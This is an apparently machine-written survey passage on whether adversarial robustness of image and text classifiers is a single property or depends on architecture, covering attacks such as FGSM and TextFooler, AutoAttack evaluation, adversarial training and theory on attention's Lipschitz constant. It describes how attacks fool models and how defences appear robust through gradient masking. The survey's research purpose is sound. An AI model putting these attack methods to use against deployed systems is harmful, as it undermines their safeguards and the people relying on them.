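# Is adversarial robustness one property, or does it depend on model architecture?

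## What it would mean for robustness to be one property

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial perturbation is an alteration chosen for its effect on the model, unlike random camera noise or accidental typing errors. An altered input that makes the model fail is called an adversarial example. Most research on the subject studies one kind of model and one kind of alteration at a time. This leaves open whether robustness is a single trait that a model has more or less of, or several traits that vary separately and depend on the model's architecture, meaning the structure of its computation rather than the weights it learns in training.

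The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then moved each value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. That amount corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). This procedure, called the fast gradient sign method, produces the altered image x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), where L is the model's error on the original image x, ∇ₓL is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and ε is the size of the step.

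Text needs a different method, because a word can't be changed by a fraction of a percent. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that rewords a passage until a classifier changes its answer. It ranks the words by how much the classifier's score changes when each one is deleted. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much on an automatic measure, and tries the rest. One film review complained of characters in "contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler substituted "engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged", and the classifier changed its answer on whether the review was positive or negative.

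### Threat models and robust accuracy

Any model fails if the attacker may change the input without limit, for instance by replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box threat model the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while in a black-box one the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, as TextFooler does.

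For images, the usual limit is on the size of the perturbation δ, which lists how much the attacker changes each number in the input. The ℓ∞ limit caps the largest single change, max|δᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. The ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance from the original input, √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ ε. The ℓ1 limit caps the total change, Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε, which allows a few large changes.

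In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on these images, which lets an attacker change every number by up to about 3% of the brightness range, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Other researchers have used an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255, which would let an attacker move seven numbers from one end of the range to the other and barely change the rest.

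Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. It is a worst case: one successful δ is enough to lose the input, however many others fail. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. An input may survive because no harmful perturbation exists or because the attack missed it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove that no allowed perturbation changes the output. Their lower bounds are often far too pessimistic.)

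The gap can be very large. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the same model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and got 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then restarted one of the component attacks 30 times instead of once and got 7.4%.

The middle figure came from AutoAttack, which has become the standard first test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the model's error and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed set. AutoAttack's versions adjust the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls, and each uses a different measure of error. The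 third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

Testing with a variety of attacks matters because a model can defeat one attack by accident. If a classifier is extremely confident in its answers, its gradients can round to zero, and a gradient attack then has no direction to follow. One such model kept 79.7% accuracy against the first of AutoAttack's four attacks but 40.2% against all four. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had for all but one. The difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

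*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It held more than 120 evaluations when its paper appeared, and anyone with a stronger attack can submit it. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop to produce an answer, because standard attacks fail on these for reasons that have little to do with robustness. AutoAttack is only a minimum test. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences that later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. It predicts that researchers will do less of this checking for large language models because attacks on them take so many resources. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds similar faults in how researchers test attacks.

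If an attack works well against convolutional networks but poorly against another architecture, the other architecture will look more robust, and readers can't tell why from the two percentages alone.

Robustness is even harder to measure in language models that produce free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attackers of these models usually face no limit on the input, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it. Whether an attack succeeded is then a matter of judgement, often made by another language model. A percentage from such a test describes only the attacks someone tried, not a defined set of allowed changes, so it is weaker evidence of robustness than robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

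### Adversarial training

The main way to raise robust accuracy is to train the model on perturbed inputs as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep that worst-case loss low on average. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of inputs with projected gradient descent and then updating the weights on the perturbed inputs.

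Unlike many later defences, this one has held up against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.0%, and AutoAttack reduced it only to 44.0%. But the formula covers only changes within S, so low error on those changes does not guarantee low error on others.

### Three ways of processing an input

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, to an image. Each filter multiplies its weights by the pixels beneath it and adds the products, then repeats this with the same weights at every position. The output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, often after shrinking them, so a number deep in the network depends on a large region of the image. The network can combine information from opposite corners only after several layers. On text, the filters slide over runs of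 consecutive words. The convolutional classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked used runs of three, four and five words.

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text or square patches in an image, and turns each into a vector. Its central operation, self-attention, computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It scores a token's query against the keys of all the tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the token a new vector, the weighted average of the values. Two distant tokens can therefore affect each other within a single layer. The weights also depend on the input, whereas a convolution's filters stay fixed once training ends. This gives an attacker an extra target, because a perturbation can change how information flows between tokens as well as the information itself.

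A state space model, such as Mamba, reads tokens one at a time and keeps past input in a hidden state h of fixed size. In the simplest form, h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t and the output is C·h_t, where x_t is the current token and A, B and C are matrices. In Mamba, the current token also affects how much the state absorbs and how quickly older content fades. The model can use earlier tokens only through this state, while a transformer can access each one separately. For images, the model scans a sequence of patches, often in more than one direction. Hybrid models mix layers of two architectures, such as attention and state space layers.

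Many papers on language models report results "across model families", meaning Llama, Qwen and other product lines, but the versions that researchers usually test are all transformers. They differ in data, size and fine-tuning, so comparing them may be informative about those factors but cannot test whether architecture matters. Outsiders may not know the architecture of closed models, and Rando and colleagues add that providers update many of them without notice. A comparison of two architectures isolates the effect of architecture only if the training recipe is the same for both.

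### Three claims in one

Saying that robustness is one property can mean at least three things. The first is generality, where a model that resists one kind of change also resists others. The second is a stable ranking, where the same architecture does best under every kind of change. The third is a common cause, where different models fail under different attacks because of the same underlying defect. People easily confuse these, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

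Generality, the idea that robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to others, has the clearest counterexample. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy under such attacks, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The trained network's accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an ℓ∞ perturbation and a small rotation and shift.

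The failure was uneven, though, since a network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations still kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, while one trained only on rotations and shifts kept 0.0%. A network can also resist two kinds of change at once. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker free to use either, compared with a ceiling of 66.2% if the two kinds of robustness did not compete. Tramèr and Boneh also infer that most images were either safe from every kind of attack they tried or safe from none, which suggests that some images are easier than others.

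They found part of the reason for such failures on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a mostly black background. The first layer of their ℓ∞-trained network had learned thresholds, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. This protected the network from an ℓ∞ attacker, who may change each pixel only a little and so could not lift most black pixels over the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels and easily push them over it. Rotations also differ from all the ℓ limits in that gradient-based attacks cannot reliably find the worst rotation or shift, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

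These results don't test the ranking claim, because Tramèr and Boneh used a single architecture for each collection of images. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformer with the same training had scored 75% where their network scored 71.0%, 25% where it scored 16.4%, and 15% where it scored 8.7%. Generality would fail for both models, but the transformer would lead every time. Now suppose that a convolutional network scored 60% against ℓ∞ perturbations and 50% against rotations, while a transformer scored 55% and 58%. Each would be fairly robust to both, but their order would flip. Statisticians call this second pattern an interaction, meaning that the difference between two architectures depends on the kind of perturbation. Establishing an interaction requires a statistical test of whether the gap between the architectures changes from one kind of perturbation to another.

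The TextFooler experiments show how models can keep the same robustness ranking across tasks without a common cause. Jin and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network (which carries a state from word to word) and BERT, a transformer. On long film reviews, the attack cut their accuracy from about 90% to 0.0%, 0.3% and 13.6%. BERT kept the most accuracy and the convolutional network the least on all five classification tasks, although the gap between the convolutional and recurrent networks was never more than about two points. Only BERT had gone through large-scale pretraining as a complete model, so its lead may owe little to its architecture. The experiments also tested only one kind of change, which is less than the ranking claim requires.

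All three architectures were weak against synonym substitution, but they mostly failed on different altered texts. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the film reviews that had fooled the convolutional network. The overlap was much larger on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where the models tested got between 49% and 68% of each other's adversarial examples right. Low overlap removes the most obvious evidence for a common cause but does not refute one, since the same defect could cause errors on different inputs in different models.

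That evidence first made a common cause attractive. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered image. They attributed this to the models' shared tendency to respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, that "adversarial example" is a label for a series of separate limitations, some of which may still be undiscovered.

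### Two ways to fail

In the cases so far, the model changed its answer when the right answer stayed the same. A model can also make the reverse mistake and keep its answer when the right one changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both errors using an oracle, an ideal judge such as a careful human, who gives the correct label o(x) for an input x. A change Δ is a nuisance if o(x + Δ) = o(x) and semantic if the two differ. A model is over-sensitive if a nuisance change alters its output, and over-invariant if a semantic change leaves its output the same.

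| | Model keeps its output | Model changes its output |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | Correct | Over-sensitivity |
| Meaning altered or gone | Over-invariance | Appropriate, though the new output may still be wrong |

To show over-invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run in reverse. They combined the part of its internal representation that determines the answer for one image with the rest of the representation of a second image, then ran the network in reverse to produce a picture. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same scores over all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in a ResNet, an ordinary convolutional network, so the failure does not depend on the reversible design.

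The two errors can trade off against each other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but models strongly trained against small perturbations still answered 3. One model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. The researchers then edited digits within that limit until they looked like other digits. The model agreed with human readers on 60% of the examples made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the same answer even for perturbations that changed the correct one.

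A better choice of limit would help only partly. Every image has some smallest change that alters what it depicts, and a model whose prediction stays constant beyond that distance is over-invariant. If the prediction is held constant only within that distance, the model may still be fooled by a larger change that preserves the meaning, because ℓ distances track human perception badly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They measured the trade-off only on MNIST. They expect it on photographs too, but no one has yet trained models robust enough to show it there. If they are right, generality fails more severely than in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 experiments, because past some point increasing one kind of robustness reduces another.

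In language, it is harder to separate changes that preserve meaning from changes that alter it. Li, Pino and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, found that existing attacks on machine translation often altered the meaning of the source sentence, in which case a different translation was correct. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, attribute part of the problem to the numerical word representations used to pick substitutes, which can place "good" and "bad" close together. Whether a change preserves meaning also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" leaves the tone of a film review intact, but it can change whether a sentence follows from one about a kid in a red hat. Jin and colleagues list this as an error that TextFooler can make.

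Researchers often call the opposite of a meaning-preserving change "semantically disruptive", and they use the phrase loosely, for anything from inserting a single "not" to putting the words in random order. As a working definition, a change is semantically disruptive when it alters or destroys the input's meaning, so that the old output is no longer correct. Changing "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good" alters the meaning, and a model can be marked against the new correct answer. If someone shuffles the sentence into nonsense, its meaning is destroyed and there may be no correct answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's oracle rejects such inputs, as it would reject a recipe submitted as a film review, and Tramèr and colleagues exclude them from their definition of over-invariance. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so before an experiment on nonsense inputs can count a failure,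 researchers have to decide whether the model should have changed its answer or only become less confident in it.

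## What theory predicts about architecture and robustness

Theories differ on what causes adversarial examples. If the cause is the data, or a behavior that nearly all networks share, then transformers and convolutional networks should fail in much the same way, but architecture should matter if the cause is model size or a particular operation such as self-attention. Most of these theories try to explain why adversarial examples exist, and their implications for architecture are often left unstated.

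### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products to get a score. An attacker working under an ℓ∞ limit of ε adds δᵢ to each input, which shifts the score by Σwᵢδᵢ. The shift is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, because then no term cancels another:

max Σwᵢδᵢ = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε·n·m

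Here n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 inputs. With ε = 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range, the score shifts by about 2,361m. Random noise of the same size shifts it far less because the terms mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the shift from noise is typically about 6m.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that most deep networks behave almost linearly, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. As evidence, they show that a single step along the gradient, with ε = 0.1, gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10. They name the radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, as the exception. Their account therefore predicts a difference in robustness between nearly linear and strongly non-linear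 models, but gives no reason to expect one between convolution and attention.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out a gap in the derivation. The shift grows with the number of inputs, but the score itself can grow at the same rate, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them took about the same change per pixel. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so changing its answer required lightening or darkening the right half enough to change a person's answer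 too. They attribute adversarial examples to overfitting, which tilts the decision boundary until it lies close to the data.

Whether the score grows as fast as the shift depends on how well the weights line up with the images. Before training, they don't line up at all. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that initial weights are usually drawn with variance 1/n. For the 224 by 224 image, this makes the mean absolute weight about 0.002 and the largest shift about 4.9, while the score is typically smaller than 1. Vulnerability then grows with √n rather than n. They proved that this holds at initialisation for a wide class of feedforward networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers connect. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial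 training and faded only under strong regularisation. Their proof does not cover self-attention.

Training several architectures at several image resolutions, with the same ε per pixel, could test the prediction by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. If they are right, vulnerability should rise with resolution at about the same rate in every architecture.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests more directly whether networks are linear in the direction of an attack. A ReLU network is made of many exactly linear pieces, and the paper found that the line from an image to its fast gradient example crosses more of them than a line in a random direction does. Its conclusion that the linear account is false seems too strong, since a path made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term accounted for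 most of the damage in practice.

### Concentration of measure

A second group of theories blames the geometry of high-dimensional data. The assumption behind them has a standard form, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, call c-isoperimetry. Take any bounded function f whose output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. If the inputs have d dimensions, then

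P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / 2cL²)

A smooth function is almost constant on some kinds of high-dimensional data, including Gaussian data and data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube.

To see what it implies, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that a model gets wrong. This function has L = 1, and it equals zero on a share μ of inputs, where μ is the model's error rate. If D is the average distance, the formula gives μ ≤ 2·exp(−d·D²/2c), and therefore

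D ≤ √(2c·ln(2/μ) / d)

Suppose the data are Gaussian, scaled so that inputs have length about 1 and c = 1. For a model with 150,528-dimensional inputs and a 1% error rate, the average distance to an error is at most 0.0084, or under 1% of the input's length. The calculation uses no property of the model except its error rate, so the same limit applies to every architecture with that error rate.

Photographs as a whole cannot satisfy this assumption with c near 1, because the same calculation would then apply to any set of images, including all those that people would put in one class. If the assumption held and half of all images showed cats, changing the average image without a cat by at most 0.9% of its length would turn it into an image with one, and people would be as easy to fool as the model. The assumption is more believable for each class separately, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem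 allows data that mixes such classes.

Even within a class, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this correlation increases with resolution, so real images do not spread out over the extra dimensions as the theory requires. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has an effective dimension of only about 40. Putting d = 40 into the formula gives D ≤ 0.51, about half the length of the input, which rules out very little. Bubeck and Sellke warn that these estimates may not suit their setting, because data confined to a small region can behave as though they had more dimensions.

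Ordinary networks are also far more vulnerable than the limit requires. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) compared two CIFAR-10 models in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. The model with ordinary training classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, but none under ℓ∞ attack. The model with a form of adversarial training classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, and 53.0% under attack. This second model made more mistakes on unaltered images, yet for most images the nearest input it misclassified was further away. So even if data geometry sets a ceiling on robustness, something else determines how far below it a given model falls, and that could include architecture.

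### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also look to the data for an explanation, but focus on what models learn from it. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises their explanation as attributing adversarial examples to features that are predictive but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Training a model only for accuracy encourages it to use that texture, which an attacker can add or remove without anyone noticing.

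To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images, chose a new class for each at random, perturbed the image slightly until a network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture of a dog, for example, could be labelled "cat" even though it still looked like a dog to a person. They then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have carried information that holds for real images.

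The perturbations might have included faint traces of visible features, so a second version of the experiment relabelled each class as the next one in the list. Anything visible in the original image then pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that fooled one network, but from which a new network learned nothing useful when trained in the same way. So some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data and others exploit faults of a single model. The original experiment shows that the first kind exists, but not how common it is.

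If non-robust features alone explained adversarial examples, different architectures trained on the same data would tend to learn the same ones, and attacks on one architecture would often work on another. Transfer experiments test this prediction. An architecture could still make some features easier to learn than others.

### A trade-off that no architecture can escape

Tramèr and Boneh used a simple artificial task to show that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. It also has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean yη and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time, while the sum of all 10,000 predicts it correctly 99.9% of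 the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can make the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input. A classifier that uses their sum is then almost always wrong, while one that uses only x₀ is unaffected. By contrast, an ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse x₀ but can hardly change the sum, which averages 300.

No classifier can resist both attacks. If the label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features, those features look like −1 and x₀ is +1 in 95% of cases. If the label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀, the weak features again look like −1 and x₀ is again +1 in 95% of cases. The classifier can't distinguish these two situations, which have opposite labels, so its error rates in them add up to at least 100%. The same is true with the labels swapped, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no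 better than always predicting the same label.

This argument applies to any classifier, whether it is a convolutional network, a transformer or a lookup table. On this task, robustness is at least two properties even if every architecture behaves identically, so a failure of robustness to generalise is not evidence that architecture matters.

Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Rowe and colleagues proved that if an attacker applies both an ℓ∞ perturbation and a small rotation or shift to the same input, no linear classifier can beat chance on this kind of task, though a non-linear one might.

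Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are more complex than the task they analyzed. On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations together reached only about 50% robust accuracy, although networks trained against each type separately did well. Part of the shortfall came from training, which masked the gradients used by the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without making the network robust to those perturbations. When Tramèr and Boneh instead combined ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts, the best network reached 83.8%. The maximum would have been 91.4% if robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to the other.

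Rowe and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 also suggest a milder conflict:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attack | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| ℓ∞ only | 53.0% | 18.5% |
| Rotation and shift only | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Both, separately and combined | 49.5% | 76.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone made the network slightly less robust to rotations than no adversarial training at all. Training against all the attacks together recovered most of the robustness to both, with a loss of four to six points. In the artificial task, a network would have had to give up one kind of robustness entirely.

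Repeating this with several architectures would help locate the cause. If the data make the trade-off unavoidable, each architecture should lose a similar amount compared with its own specialised versions. If one architecture lost nothing, the others' losses would have to come from the model or its training.

### Parameter count and smoothness

Bubeck and Sellke's main result relates a model's size to its smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy, d-dimensional training examples with error below the noise level, then L must be at least √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

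The proof starts with a single smooth function, which is almost constant on data that satisfy isoperimetry and so rarely takes the value +1 on some inputs and −1 on others. The chance that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels. Rearranging this gives the bound. A model can memorise the data with about n parameters, but needs about nd to do so smoothly.

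Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. For ImageNet, they estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters would be needed, when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They describe all this as highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images.

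The factor of d depends on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) showed that the law still holds under weaker concentration, but only if a measure of the model's complexity is at most 61 times the number of training examples. That measure is at least nearly four times the parameter count, so a model with nd parameters exceeds the limit once d passes about 16, and the guarantee then weakens. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption. Peter reports that its bound for bounded data is of order √(n/p), without the factor of d.

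The law does not distinguish between architectures with the same number of parameters. It also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, and *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows that meeting it is not always enough. Under the paper's assumptions, a random features model, which is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, becomes more sensitive to perturbations as the training set grows, however many parameters it has. The paper also analyses the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by how its output responds to small changes in its initial weights. With an activation function that gives the same output for x and −x, this model becomes robust as soon as the law permits.

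Two models of equal size can therefore differ completely in robustness, depending on which weights are trained and which activation function they use. An experiment that compares a large transformer with a small convolutional network can't separate these effects from the effect of size. Separating them would require varying the parameter count within each architecture and checking whether a gap remains at equal counts.

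### The missing bound for self-attention

The clearest theoretical difference between convolution and attention also concerns the Lipschitz constant. In a convolutional network, each layer can stretch a perturbation by at most a fixed factor set by its weights, and multiplying these factors gives a limit for the whole network. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no such limit.

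The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If a token equals zero, its score against every other token is also zero, so it attends to all of them equally and its output is their average. If an attacker moves it slightly away from zero, its attention shifts towards tokens at one end of the range. The output's rate of change includes the tokens' variance multiplied by a constant from the weights. Tokens at +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, while tokens at +1,000 and −1,000 have a variance of a million. Because the variance has no upper limit, the rate has none either.

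This does not make transformers less robust in practice. Fifty convolutional layers that each stretch a perturbation by up to a factor of two have a finite limit, but it is about 10¹⁵. Self-attention also has a finite limit when its inputs cannot grow without bound, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the normalisation layers in transformers ensure this. (Normalisation brings a problem of its own. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that it amplifies changes without limit as the numbers within a token become nearly equal.)

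Castin and colleagues proved that, for bounded inputs, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. On real text, they measured slower growth in the language models BERT and GPT-2, at about the fourth root. They reached square-root growth by constructing vectors and feeding them directly to the attention layer. An attacker who can only change words or pixels may be unable to produce such vectors.

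A transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 patches processes 196 tokens, and one that uses 8 by 8 patches processes 784. With the smaller patches, the upper limit for each attention layer doubles, or rises by about 41% if it grows with the fourth root of the number of tokens. If this limit matters for robustness, a transformer with smaller patches should be more vulnerable, other things being equal.

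Replacing the attention itself would be a better test. Kim and colleagues designed a version that scores tokens by their distance from each other and, unlike standard attention, has a global limit on how much its output can change relative to its input. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) goes further by presenting a transformer whose output never changes by more than its query does when the other tokens are fixed. Training such a model and a standard one with the same recipe would show whether lacking the limit reduces robust accuracy. For state space models, theorists argue instead that perturbations shrink as the hidden state decays.

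### Vision transformers under adversarial training

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies how adversarial training changes attention. In its model, an image is a short sequence of patches. One patch carries a signal that identifies the class, and the rest are noise. The transformer has one attention layer followed by fixed output weights, and the attacker can move each patch by up to τ. The outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal's strength, ‖μ‖.

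When τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, training goes much as it would without an attacker, and the model learns to attend to the signal patch. For larger τ, up to about ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned, so every patch keeps about the same weight and the transformer becomes a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and with M patches it needs M times as many training steps. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier can achieve an error rate below 25% under attack.

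If this is right, architecture affects robustness only when perturbations are weak. To test this, researchers could train vision transformers against increasingly large perturbations and measure how evenly attention spreads over the patches. They could also train a copy whose attention is fixed to be uniform. The gap in robustness between the two models should shrink as the perturbations grow.

The theory analyzes a model much simpler than a working vision transformer, with no separate feedforward layers, and the boundaries between the regimes involve unknown constants. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments on artificial data used at most 22 training examples and set τ to 5% of the signal strength. These experiments confirm that robustness requires enough data and a strong enough signal, but are less informative about the collapse of attention at larger τ, which a separate experiment examines.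 The theory also does not rank transformers against convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues compare their model's training time with that in an earlier analysis of convolutional networks, but the two analyses make different assumptions, and a guarantee of faster training does not imply greater robustness.

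## Comparisons of architectures trained under matched conditions

Most experiments on whether architecture affects robustness have compared vision transformers with convolutional networks. The first results, reported in early 2021, favoured transformers. Shao and colleagues found that convolutions seemed to make a model easier to attack, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers pre-trained on very large datasets performed better on corrupted or restyled photographs.

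Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons were unfair. They usually paired ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, training epochs (passes through the data) and augmentation (random alterations that make training images more varied). Any of these differences could have produced the gap in robustness.

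### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues replaced ViT-B with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their accuracy on unaltered images was almost equal, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 reduced accuracy to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, about 16 times larger. Both models fell to zero at that limit, so a useful comparison required adversarial training.

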